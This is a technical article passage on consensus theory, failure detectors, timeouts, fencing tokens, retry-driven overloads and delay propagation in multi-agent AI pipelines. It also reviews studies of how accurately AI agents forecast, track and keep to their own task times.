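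Real limits on time also remove the impossibility. Dolev and colleagues examined 32 combinations of assumptions about speed, delay, message order and what a process can do in one step. With known limits on both message delay and differences in speed, a group can tolerate any number of crashes. A limit on message delay alone does not generally help if a process may take arbitrarily long between reading a message and sending its reply. AI agents often make a model call or web search of unknown length before replying, so a faster network does not solve the problem.

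The group can again tolerate any number of crashes, even without time limits, if a process can send a message to everyone in one step and all messages arrive in the order they were sent. A shared log can provide both guarantees. Each agent posts its preference, and all of them adopt the first entry. But the log has to keep running, and if several machines hold copies of it, they must reach consensus on the order of entries.

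An engineer might object that endless runs are too rare to matter, since they require delay after delay at exactly the wrong moment, and nothing in an ordinary network arranges this. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result does not rule out solutions in practice, and called for models with more realistic timing. Borrill (2026), in *Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet*, argues that the theorem describes one model of a network and is not a law of physics. He proposes links on which every exchange succeeds or fails within a known time. This would remove doubt about the link, but the agent at the other end could still take any length of time to answer.

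Groups rarely stay undecided forever, as the objection says. But a timing promise requires a decision by a set time, and the noon post fails if the agents agree at 13:00. Long but finite delays do occur. Kleppmann (2016), in notes on a locking algorithm called Redlock, cites program pauses of several minutes and an incident at GitHub in which packets spent about 90 seconds in the network. Burrows reports that Chubby typically elects a new main server in a few seconds but sometimes takes as long as 30 seconds. A group that cannot limit its members' delays cannot guarantee when it will decide, even if it nearly always decides quickly.

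### Deciding only while delays are bounded

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) separated safety from liveness. Its protocols never produce conflicting decisions, however long the delays, but they guarantee a decision only when delays are bounded.

The protocols work for both forms of partial synchrony, whether the maximum delay is unknown or is known but holds only after some unknown moment. In the second form, the maximum has to hold only long enough for the protocol to finish.

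Dwork and colleagues reject the simpler idea of guessing a maximum delay and treating any member that exceeds it as faulty. If the guess is too low, every member could soon count as faulty, and the protocol guarantees nothing about what faulty members decide.

One agent proposes a value and decides on it once enough others confirm that they have switched to it. With three agents and at most one crash, the proposer needs one confirmation. Suppose the analyst proposes "hold" and the research agent confirms. The analyst can then decide even though the publishing agent is silent. If the publishing agent later tries to propose "publish", it must first hear from one of the other two. Both have already switched to "hold", so it must propose "hold" too. If too many messages are late, no proposal gets enough confirmations, and the agents try again later.

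Two agents would not be enough, because each would have to be able to decide alone in case the other had crashed. If both were only slow, one might decide to publish while the other decided to hold back.

The table gives Dwork and colleagues' figures for the smallest group that can reach consensus despite *t* faulty members. In an omission fault, a member fails to send or receive some messages.

| Kind of fault | Synchronous | Partially synchronous | Asynchronous |
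|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | No minimum | 2*t* + 1 | Impossible |
| Omission | No minimum | 2*t* + 1 | Impossible |
| Byzantine, with signatures that nobody can forge | No minimum | 3*t* + 1 | Impossible |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3*t* + 1 | 3*t* + 1 | Impossible |

The middle column applies when message delays are uncertain, whether or not the members' speeds are too. A partially synchronous group of three can survive one crash, and a group of five can survive two. Chubby follows this rule. It keeps five copies of its database, and three of them must be running.

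A slow period that affects every agent at once does not count towards *t*, provided that it ends. If all three agents depend on the same overloaded model service, they still reach the same decision, but later. A silent choir, by contrast, could mislead its receiver during such a slowdown.

### Timeouts that are sometimes wrong

To make progress, the agents still need some way to stop waiting for a crashed member. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, worked out how accurate such a method has to be. In their model, each process has a failure detector, which keeps a list of processes suspected of having crashed. The detector may list a healthy process and later remove it, and two processes' lists may differ.

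The weakest type they consider has two properties:

- **Completeness:** from some time on, every crashed process is permanently on the list of at least one working process.
- **Accuracy:** from some time on, there is at least one working process that no working process suspects.

Completeness and accuracy are each useless alone, because a detector can be complete by suspecting every process or accurate by suspecting none. Together, they are enough for consensus if a majority of processes keep working. The detector can keep making mistakes forever, as long as it eventually stops suspecting one working process.

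A timeout that grows after each mistake can provide these properties in many practical systems. Suppose the research agent sends a heartbeat every minute, and the analyst suspects it has stopped after three minutes without one. If a heartbeat then arrives, the analyst stops suspecting the agent and doubles the timeout to six minutes. If the longest gap between heartbeats is 20 minutes, the analyst can make at most three mistakes, at timeouts of 3, 6 and 12 minutes, before the timeout reaches 24. In a fully asynchronous system, the gaps could keep growing, and so could the number of mistakes.

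An inaccurate timeout is acceptable because a process that suspects another has stopped only quits waiting for it, and still cannot decide alone. Chandra and Toueg showed that if the failure detector never works properly, the group may fail to decide, but its members will not reach conflicting decisions.

Chandra and Toueg contrast their approach with Isis, a system that forces any process suspected of having crashed to crash, so that the suspicion becomes true. A manager of AI agents could similarly shut down a late agent before reassigning its task. This works only if the manager can confirm the shutdown, and an agent that it cannot reach may still be running.

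These results concern crashes, but AI agents can also get stuck without crashing. The program around a model can keep sending heartbeats while the model repeats the same failed search, so a heartbeat does not show that the work is advancing. An inactive agent may also be healthy. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, examined 178,799 production sessions from one day and found that sessions often sat idle for minutes to hours between steps. They recommend that systems distinguish "done" sessions from "waiting" ones.

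### What uncertain speed costs

Uncertainty about speed makes agreement slower, even when every delay has a known limit. *Bounds on the Time to Reach Agreement* (Attiya, Dwork and colleagues, 1991) studied processes whose steps take between *c*₁ and *c*₂, with messages that arrive within time *d*. The ratio *C* = *c*₂/*c*₁ measures the uncertainty.

A process in this model has no clock and measures time by counting its own steps. To be sure that time *d* has passed, it must count *d*/*c*₁ steps in case it is running at full speed. If it is running as slowly as possible, those steps take *c*₂ × *d*/*c*₁ = *Cd*. So a timeout meant to cover one message delay can last *C* times that delay.

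Standard protocols for synchronous systems need *f* + 1 rounds to tolerate *f* crashes. If every round may require a timeout, the total is about (*f* + 1)*Cd*. Attiya and colleagues found a protocol that takes about 2*fd* + *Cd*, and proved that no protocol can guarantee less than (*f* − 1)*d* + *Cd*. With *f* = 2 and *d* = 1 minute, the times in minutes are:

| *C* | A timeout in every round | Their protocol | Proved minimum |
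|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 30 | 14 | 11 |
| 30 | 90 | 34 | 31 |

The protocol saves time by proceeding in numbered phases. An agent may choose only "hold" in even phases and only "publish" in odd ones, and it decides only when it knows that no agent decided in the previous phase. As soon as any agent's message for the current phase arrives, the others can move on without waiting for a timeout. An agent waits the full timeout only if no such message comes, and by the end of that phase every working agent has decided. The group therefore incurs the delay *Cd* only once, but the lower bound shows that it cannot avoid this delay entirely.

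Chang and colleagues' measurements suggest how large *C* might be for AI agents. Within a single run of a coding agent, the time for the same kind of model call varied by a factor of up to 30. The true *C* could be higher, since this is only the range they observed. A program with a good clock does not need to count steps, but it still has to allow for the slowest step of the agent it is watching. If steps take between ten seconds and five minutes, a four-minute silence does not prove that the agent has crashed.

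### Choosing a timeout when run times have a long tail

Many AI agents have no known limit on how long a step can take. Chang and colleagues found that run times were heavy-tailed, ranging from seconds to several hours across ten applications. Any timeout a manager chooses will therefore sometimes mistake a late agent for a stopped one.

*AgentCgroup* (2026) reports a median of 8.1 minutes for coding tasks, with means of 5.8 minutes for one model and 10.8 for another. As an illustration, suppose a research agent's median is 8 minutes, and that the share of healthy runs still going after *t* minutes is 32/*t*², for any *t* above about 6. The mean is then about 11 minutes. Suppose also that 2% of all runs crash silently. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an agent that has not reported back has really crashed:

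| Timeout (minutes) | Healthy runs it cuts off | Chance that a silent agent has crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 14% |
| 40 | 2% | 51% |
| 80 | 0.5% | 80% |
| 160 | 0.1% | 94% |

If the manager declares the agent dead after 40 minutes, five times the median, it still has only an even chance of being right. With this kind of tail, a healthy run that has already lasted *t* minutes needs another *t* minutes on average.

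Replacing a late agent can make sense even if it is still alive. A new run takes 11 minutes on average, so once an agent has run for longer than that, a replacement will probably finish sooner if the delay was bad luck, such as a slow website. If the job itself is hard, the replacement will be just as slow. A job that always takes 30 minutes will never finish under a 16-minute timeout, however many agents try it. A manager can avoid this by extending the timeout after each failed attempt, much as Chandra and Toueg's detector does.

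Experiments on AI systems show that a time limit can cut off useful work or prolong failing work. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025) tested limits between 60 and 150 seconds on robots controlled by a language model. Limits of 60 and 80 seconds cut off more runs early, especially in harder conditions, while 120 and 150 seconds mostly allowed more retries that seldom succeeded, so the researchers chose 100 seconds. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), which measured answers against a 2.1-second deadline, the slow answers were the most useful. Answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning all missed the deadline, but their average gain was 0.526, compared with 0.049 for answers with no reasoning. A manager therefore needs to know whether its slow runs tend to be failures or careful work before cutting them off.

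Some systems base the timeout on the worker's estimate. In Foojay's *When an agent dies after saying yes* (2026), Mauro Mura describes a job dispatcher that allows twice the estimate plus 30 seconds. For an estimate of 8 minutes, the limit is 16.5 minutes, which would cut off about 12% of healthy runs in the example above. After one restart, the manager checked deadlines before reading the results that had arrived while it was down, so it marked finished jobs overdue and ran them again. It now waits five seconds before its first check, which usually prevents this.

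Another approach limits the time between progress reports instead of the length of the whole run. Marcus, a system for coordinating coding agents, has a mode that gives a new task 80 seconds to show activity, including a short grace period. The limit rises to 150 seconds when the task is between a quarter and three quarters done, and falls to 75 seconds near the end. This can detect a crash within minutes even if the job takes hours, but a working agent may exceed the limit during a single long model call.

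### When the "dead" agent comes back

With every timeout in the table above, a manager will sometimes replace an agent that is still working. Suppose the research agent falls silent at 09:10 while it waits for a slow website, and at 09:30 a manager gives the task to a second research agent. The second agent saves its table at 09:55, and the analyst starts on it at 10:00. At 10:05 the first agent finishes and saves its older table over the new one. The two agents have done the same research twice, and the analyst's report now cites figures that are no longer in the folder.

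The MCP rule that a sender should ignore answers after a cancellation does not prevent this, because the first agent writes directly to the folder. Having the agent check its lease before saving would not be enough either. Kleppmann points out that a program can pause between the check and the write, and that the network can delay the write after it is sent. The folder could reject writes that arrive after the lease's expiry time, but only if its clock is right.

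Kleppmann recommends a fencing token, a number that increases each time an agent receives the lease. The first research agent gets 33 and the second gets 34, and each includes its number with every write. The folder's software stores the highest number it has received. Once the second agent has written with 34, the software rejects any write from the first agent with 33, regardless of how late it arrives or what any clock shows. etcd, a data store that programs use for coordination, includes a demonstration in which a client resumes after its lease has expired and the storage rejects its write.

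This version has a gap if the first agent wakes at 09:50. The folder has not yet received the number 34, so it accepts the old table, which an analyst might read before the second agent replaces it at 09:55. The second agent can prevent this by registering its number with the folder when it starts. Mura's dispatcher avoids the problem because its database accepts a result only if the job is still assigned to that worker under that attempt number, so the first agent's result becomes invalid at 09:30.

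The numbers must never repeat or go backwards, even if the machine that issues them fails. Kleppmann notes that a counter on one machine can't guarantee this, and that several machines would probably need a consensus algorithm to do so. Chubby provides such numbers, and Burrows describes the receiver's check as a single added "if" statement. Chubby's underlying algorithm uses clocks only to make progress, so bad timing can delay a new number but can't make Chubby issue the same number twice.

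A fencing token protects only those resources that check it. An email server or a public website will usually accept a request from either agent. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, warns that during a task lasting weeks, an agent's process may restart and messages may arrive late, twice or never. Kleppmann advises asking what happens if two workers both believe they hold the lock. A simple timeout is good enough if the result is a few cents of extra computing or a duplicate notification, but the system needs the token check if the result is a corrupted file or a wrong dose of a drug. In the pipeline, two agents can safely research the same figures, but the noon post should go through a program that accepts only the current token number.

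Agent frameworks may not include such checks. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, reviewed several, including MetaGPT, in which agents publish their results to a shared pool. An agent can see what others have published, but not whether it is reading an outdated version or whether two agents are about to make conflicting changes. Meiklejohn found similar problems across the field, where agents change shared data without formal control or a specification of which failures the system should survive.

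## How does one missed deadline spread through a pipeline?

A pipeline can often miss its final deadline even when its agents rarely miss theirs. Suppose a report depends on twenty agents, each of which keeps its promise 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty deliver on time is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To raise that chance to 95%, each agent would have to keep its promise about 99.7% of the time.

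One agent's delay doesn't always delay the report, because an agent further down the pipeline may make up the time. The 36% figure also assumes that agents miss their deadlines for unrelated reasons.

### Outages that hit every agent

Agents that call the same model service often fail together. Suppose an outage at a shared provider makes all twenty agents late in 2% of runs. Each agent still keeps 95% of its promises overall, and its other misses are independent of the other agents' misses.

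| Chance that | Independent misses | Shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty agents are on time | 36% | 53% |
| Five or more are late in the same run | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| An agent and its backup are both late | 0.25% | 2.1% |

The shared provider makes a run with no missed deadlines more likely, because the same number of misses occur in fewer runs. But it makes a backup much less useful, since a replacement that calls the same provider is usually late for the same reason.

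Switching to another model from the same provider may not help an agent meet its deadline. IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records 78 minutes of raised error rates across Anthropic's Claude models, starting at 09:50 UTC. A research agent with a table due at 10:00 would have gained little by switching between Claude models.

In older data, from status reports up to August 2024, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) found no correlation between outages at different providers, and suggested using one provider as a backup for another. Their paper, *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, also measured how often an incident affected every tracked service at a provider. About 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its tracked services, whereas only 8% of OpenAI's affected all four.

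But rival providers can share infrastructure. Constantin reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic was renting a data centre from SpaceX, whose own model is Grok. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), SpaceXAI said that a failure at its Memphis compute centre had affected some of its partners, but no public information confirmed a common cause for all three outages.

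### Why delays add up and early finishes do not

Suppose each stage in a chain has a 60-minute slot and takes either 50 or 70 minutes, with equal odds. A stage cannot start before its slot begins or before the previous stage has finished, so the chain runs late on average even though the average stage takes exactly 60 minutes.

If *d*ₙ is the duration of stage *n* in minutes, the lateness after that stage is

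*L*ₙ = max(0, *L*ₙ₋₁ + *d*ₙ − 60), with *L*₀ = 0.

The maximum appears because the next stage cannot use the time freed by an early finish. After one stage, the lateness is 0 or 10 minutes, with a mean of 5. Two stages have four equally likely outcomes. The lateness is 0 if both stages are fast or if a slow one comes before a fast one. It is 10 minutes if a fast stage comes before a slow one, because the ten minutes saved in the first slot are lost. It is 20 minutes if both are slow, which brings the mean to 7.5.

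If each stage could start as soon as the previous one ended, early and late finishes would cancel out, and the mean deviation from the plan would be zero. This comparison is slightly unfair because the reader of a noon report may gain nothing from getting it at 11:50, so the last column of the table counts early finishes as zero deviation.

| Stages | Mean lateness with fixed starts (minutes) | Mean deviation with immediate starts (minutes) | Mean lateness with immediate starts (minutes) |
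|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 31 | 0 | 18 |

Transport planners use similar equations. *Managing delay in tail assignment* (2026), which models Air France flights, splits a flight's arrival delay into the delay it had at departure and the delay added on the way. Time on the ground before the next flight can absorb some of the arrival delay. In *Integrating Delay-Absorption Capability into Flight Departure Delay Prediction* (2025), an aircraft that arrives late by less than its buffer still departs on time. If the delay is longer than the buffer, only the excess passes to the next flight. Agents can have buffers too, though they may use up any extra time a planner gives them.

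A scheduler entry set for 10:00 makes the analyst agent wait until then even if the research agent finishes its table early, usually for no good reason. The research agent can instead promise the table by 10:00 at the latest and send a delivery message that starts the analyst as soon as the table is ready. Others can still plan around the promise, and the pipeline keeps the time saved by an early finish. Only stages with an outside reason for their start time, such as the noon post, need a fixed one.

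Starting each task as soon as its inputs arrive does not remove the lateness where several branches meet. If an analyst needs tables from two research agents, and each agent is equally likely to be ten minutes early or ten minutes late, the analyst starts late three times out of four. On average, it starts five minutes behind plan. With five such sources, it starts late 31 times out of 32.

### Waiting, going ahead or asking again

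When the table is missing at 10:00, the analyst can wait for it, start without it, or request it again. Suppose the table arrives at 10:25 and the analysis takes two hours.

If the analyst waits, its report is ready at 12:25, and the whole delay reaches the publishing agent. The analyst can limit the damage by checking how much time is left. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a guide for engineers who run large services, recommends that each server pass on the remaining time instead of setting a new limit. If server A has 30 seconds and uses 7 before calling server B, B has 23. Similarly, at 10:25 the analyst has 95 minutes until noon, so it can write a shorter report or warn the publishing agent immediately. If it ignores the noon deadline, it may spend two hours on a report that nobody uses.

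If the analyst starts at 10:00 with yesterday's figures, the post goes out on time. Railway planners call the equivalent a no-wait strategy. *Finding Robust Periodic Timetables by Integrating Delay Management* (2019) defines this as a strategy in which no train waits for delayed passengers from other trains. It keeps one line's delay from spreading to another, but some passengers miss their connections. In the pipeline, the analyst avoids passing on a delay by passing on old data. The publishing agent cannot tell that the figures are old unless the analyst labels them, and an overseer who checks only punctuality will not notice the failure either.

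Like a premature timeout, requesting the table again can duplicate the research if the first agent is only slow. The repeated request also adds work to whatever service was causing the delay.

### How retries keep a slow service slow

Google gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the senders retry those a second later, along with 10,100 new requests. The server now receives 10,200 and rejects 200, and the excess keeps growing.

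Retries also multiply when several layers make them. Suppose the analyst calls the research agent, which calls a search tool, which calls a model service. If each caller makes up to four attempts, one request from the analyst can produce 4³ = 64 calls to the model service.

Such an overload can outlast its cause. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls this a metastable failure. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from another program cuts its capacity to 600, and retries raise the load to 1,400. When capacity returns to 1,000, the load still exceeds it, so the overload continues. The 2022 paper attributes 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to metastable failures.

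Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, reproduced the effect with three language models, each running on a single GPU. Calls normally arrived at 0.6 times the system's capacity, but for 107 seconds they arrived at 2.7 times capacity. The client program gave up on a call after two minutes and retried it up to three times. Without retries, the service for the model they studied most closely recovered eight to nine minutes after the burst. With retries, none of the three models gave a complete answer to any call made in the twelve minutes after the burst, because four attempts per call had raised the normal load from 0.6 to 2.4 times capacity. After a smaller burst, at 1.5 times capacity, all three recovered despite the retries.

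Stopping work on abandoned calls was not enough. With cancellation and retries both on, only 13–38% of the calls from those twelve minutes got an answer. In traces of one model, a typical retry waited in the queue until less than half a second before its two-minute deadline. The client then gave up on it too, and the next retry went to the back of the queue.

Zhang and Wang found two kinds of remedy that worked:

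- **Limiting retries:** A program in front of the service refused retries beyond 10% of first attempts. Service recovered, but only about half of the calls from the burst got an answer.
- **Joining the running work:** The program attached each retry to the work already under way for the same call. Every call got an answer, though a third to a half of those from the burst came after the two-minute limit.

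The second remedy failed when the work was cancelled as soon as the client left, because the retry then had no work to join. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling solved this. MCP's rule that a sender should cancel a request when it times out therefore works better for a sender that is giving up than for one that is about to retry. These tests used artificial prompts and one retry policy, so the exact thresholds will differ elsewhere.

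The timing of retries matters as well as their number. In a test for *ContinuityBench* (2026), 100 requests switched at once to a backup provider with a strict rate limit. The provider rejected most of them, and these were all retried exactly two seconds later, so the requests kept arriving together and made the backup unusable. Adding random variation to the waits fixed the problem. Pipelines with fixed start times are prone to the same problem, because agents that all start at 10:00 with the same timeout tend to retry at the same moment.

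Agent software differs in how carefully it retries calls to a model service. *Composable Building Blocks for Resilient Asynchronous Code* (2026) describes Strands, a widely used toolkit, as making up to six attempts, with growing waits between them, when the service limits its requests. Strands had no timeout or rate limit of its own for model calls. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that an agent wait out a limit of a minute or less, but switch provider or stop if the limit is longer. If the service is overloaded, the agent should switch to a backup after two or three tries, and if its paid credit has run out, it should not retry at all. When a provider states how long the wait will be, a late agent can use that figure to send the next agent a revised promise.

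### Assigning work in advance

If the agent that made a timing promise is slow, its teammates may sit idle even though they could have done the task themselves. The alternative is to let agents pick tasks as they go. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, March 2026) compared the two approaches.

Each team in the study had one to five copies of the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The team wrote a mathematics library, or a program to analyse sales data or draw graphics. Every job had twenty subtasks, each a single Python function. In the most parallel version, eighteen subtasks were independent of one another. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain in which each needed the one before it. The most serial version had a chain of sixteen. The agents worked in rounds, and the researchers ran each combination five times.

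In one experiment, a program assigned all the subtasks at the start. In the other, the agents claimed subtasks themselves and exchanged messages about who would do what.

| Median result | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Straggler gap | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36× | 0.88× |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |

The straggler gap is the difference between the slowest agent's time in a round and the average agent's. Teams that chose their own tasks lost less time to slow members, because faster agents could pick up unfinished work. But these teams were slower overall, and typically slower than a single agent. Agents overwrote each other's files and tried to write functions before the ones they depended on existed. In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting task in the first round, with one planning to use three decimal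 places and another two. In another run, an agent reported being blocked on the same task for thirteen rounds in a row.

Even perfect coordination would have had limited benefits. By Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of the work can run in parallel, *s* agents can speed it up by a factor of at most 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). With the researchers' *p* values of 0.9 for the parallel version, 0.5 for the mixed one and 0.2 for the serial one, five agents could achieve speedups of at most 3.6×, 1.7× and 1.2×, respectively.

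The results support settling in advance who does what, which is one part of a timing promise. They do not test the part about time, since no agent promised to finish by a given moment. The program gave each chain of dependent subtasks to a single agent, so the results also do not show how a delay passes from one agent to the next. The gap in speed may be larger than the medians suggest, because Mieczkowski and colleagues excluded runs that remained unfinished after repeated attempts, and only the teams that chose their own tasks had needed repeat attempts. The failed tests occurred during the work, and agents reported their own subtasks as done, so the figures do not measure the quality of the finished programs.

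The subtasks were also very short. Saving a second or so per round could not make up for the conflicts, but an agent that runs for hours might hold up its teammates for much longer. With long jobs, it may be better to assign the work in advance and let another agent take over only after a missed deadline. Mieczkowski and colleagues cite MapReduce, a system for processing large data sets, which runs extra copies of slow tasks and uses whichever finishes first. They did not test advance assignment combined with takeovers on their teams. A pipeline that used both would need fencing tokens or a similar check on late results.

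## How well do AI agents predict and keep their own times?

Handing a job to another agent after a missed deadline makes sense only if the deadline was realistic. In the pipeline, the research agent sets the deadline by forecasting at 08:00 how long the table will take. If the analyst instead gives it until 10:00, the agent has to use that time without running over. While it works, it has to notice that 10:00 is close, or that a figure it fetched an hour ago may be out of date. Afterwards, it may have to report how long the work took. An agent can be good at one of these four skills and poor at another.

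The best-known measure of AI and time is the time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which is the length of task that an agent completes with a given reliability. METR measures that length by how long a human expert takes, so an agent might finish a ten-hour task in twenty minutes. The time horizon therefore doesn't measure how long agents take, or how well they predict and keep their own times.

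### Forecasts made before the work starts

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the broadest test of these skills. It uses 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to programming, office work and AI research. It tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses, programs that call a model repeatedly and connect it to tools. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but there seem to be no published timing results for either model yet.

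The researchers asked each agent how many minutes a task would take. In a separate session, they gave the agent the same task without a time limit and measured how long it took.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast (minutes) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Median run time (minutes) | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Typical error, in either direction | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |
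| Average ratio of forecast to run time | 1.3 | 3 | 1.4 |

The typical error treats both directions alike, so forecasting 30 minutes for a 10-minute run and 10 minutes for a 30-minute run both count as 3×. In the last row, overestimates and underestimates cancel out. (Both rows are geometric means.)

Sol mostly overestimates its times by a steady factor, so a scheduler could remove much of the error by dividing Sol's forecasts by three. This would not work for Fable and Astra, whose forecasts can be far too high or far too low. About a third of their forecasts were too low, and an agent that had promised those times would have missed its deadline.

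Even Sol's correction may not carry over to other work. An earlier post on the same project, *your agents are not time aware*, reports that Sol overestimated its times by a factor of 9.9 on the 136 tasks it completed successfully. This may be because that version of the test had twice as many questions from GPQA, a science exam, and agents overestimate most on short tasks.

Some forecasts hardly depend on the task. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had two older agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, rebuild programs from their compiled versions. Both agents guessed about 90 minutes for most of the programs. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked good, but GPT-5.5 took only 17.5 minutes. Letting newer models read the documentation or try out the program first did not consistently improve their forecasts, and it made Sol's longer.

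*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), an earlier and smaller study, also found overestimates, using 68 tasks that took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Garikaparthi's summary that estimates were four to seven times too long applies only to these two OpenAI models. The two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, usually underestimated, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual times.

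Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. They were nearly perfect on random pairs, in many of which one task took two to four times as long as the other. He then picked 26 difficult pairs, including 11 in which the task labelled harder finished sooner. For example, writing a cache program (labelled hard) took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle (labelled medium) took 10.1. GPT-5 was right on 2 of the 11, and the other models on 5 or 6.

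Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 judged time by apparent difficulty, but the evidence for this is thin. A model that guesses has a 3.3% chance of scoring 2 or less, so if four models guess independently, the chance that at least one scores that low is about one in eight. A difference of 0.7 seconds also rarely matters for scheduling. The result on random pairs may matter more in practice, since it suggests that a manager can ask a model which of two very different jobs to start first, even if it cannot trust the model's estimates in minutes.

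Time estimates for six longer tasks that used tools were off by a factor of five to ten, but six tasks are too few to compare with the 222 in AgentTime.

### Warnings during the work

A bad forecast does less harm if the agent corrects it early. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could do this, mostly measuring tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, instead of minutes. Each model first did a task without a limit. The researchers then replayed the record to the same model and, after every step, asked it to estimate a range for how much more it would need. The model could also declare that it could no longer finish the task. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, web-style searches, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse.

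All five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, on every type of task. Even in the best case, only half of the predicted ranges contained the true figure. On runs that failed, the models still expected success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and their expectations dropped sharply only in the last fifth.

If the research agent behaved like this with the two hours between 08:00 and 10:00, then at 09:12 it would probably still expect to succeed, and it would probably give no warning until after 09:36. The analyst, who takes silence to mean that the work is on schedule, would have less than 24 minutes to find other figures.

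Late warnings can still be worth acting on. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping a run at the first declaration of failure would save 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, but would lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the abandoned runs would have succeeded. The saving was close to zero on searches, which usually ended before any warning came.

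A manager cannot assume that the agent that does the work best is also the best forecaster. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the most searches, but the ranges Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted contained the true cost more often (36.5% of the time, compared with 23.1% for Opus).

These underestimates and the overestimates in AgentTime come from different tasks and models, but a single agent could make both errors, because minutes depend on speed as well as on the amount of text. For example, an agent that expects to write 10,000 tokens at 10 a second will forecast 17 minutes, but if it needs 20,000 tokens and writes 80 a second, it will finish in about four. *your agents are not time aware* reports that agents tend to underestimate their writing speed, though neither study tested this explanation. Until someone does, a scheduler shouldn't use an agent's estimate of its speed to convert its token estimates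 into minutes.

### Working for a requested time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also added a sentence to each task asking the agent to work for a full *N* minutes. Each agent did each task three times in fresh sessions, usually with each request four times as long as the last, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The longest request across all tasks was 60 hours. Agents could check the time and decided when to stop, unless they reached a hidden cutoff at twice the longest request for that task.

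| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended within 5% of the request | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Ended earlier | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Ended later | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical deviation from the request | 2.86× | 1.77× | 1.18× |
| Increase in run time when the request is 16 times longer | 1.9× | 5.0× | 12.1× |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It usually overran the shortest requests and stopped early on the longest, after a median of 0.3 times the requested period. The requested time had more effect on open-ended work. On one optimisation problem, Fable ran for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes. Astra's misses were mostly small overruns, with a median of 1.15 times the request, and most of them came on the shortest requests.

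The agents were told to fill a period, whereas a timing promise only requires them to finish by the end of it. If early finishes counted as successes, the on-time shares would be 59% for Fable, 52% for Sol and 66% for Astra, which makes the three agents look much more alike. These shares are only a rough guide to how the agents would treat a deadline, because they were never asked to finish early. When Fable did overrun a task's shortest request, it typically took 1.8 times as long as requested, so a downstream agent would have to wait far longer for it than for Astra.

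Because Fable and Astra ran in different harnesses, the researchers swapped the harnesses on 34 of the tasks. For a given model, every row covers the same 98 runs.

| Model and harness | Ended within 5% | Typical deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 5% | 3.14× |
| Fable 5.1 in Codex | 1% | 2.99× |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 61% | 1.10× |
| GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code | 27% | 1.34× |

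Most of the gap comes from the model, since Fable did no better in Codex and Astra stayed well ahead in either harness. But switching harnesses more than halved the share of Astra's runs that ended on time. Some of that loss may come from OpenRouter, the outside service that connected the swapped models. When the researchers repeated 20 of Astra's Codex runs through OpenRouter, 7 ended on time instead of 12.

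The records show that Fable sometimes overran because it did most of its thinking before it first checked the clock, then counted the requested time from that moment. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes before checking the clock and answered after 15 minutes.

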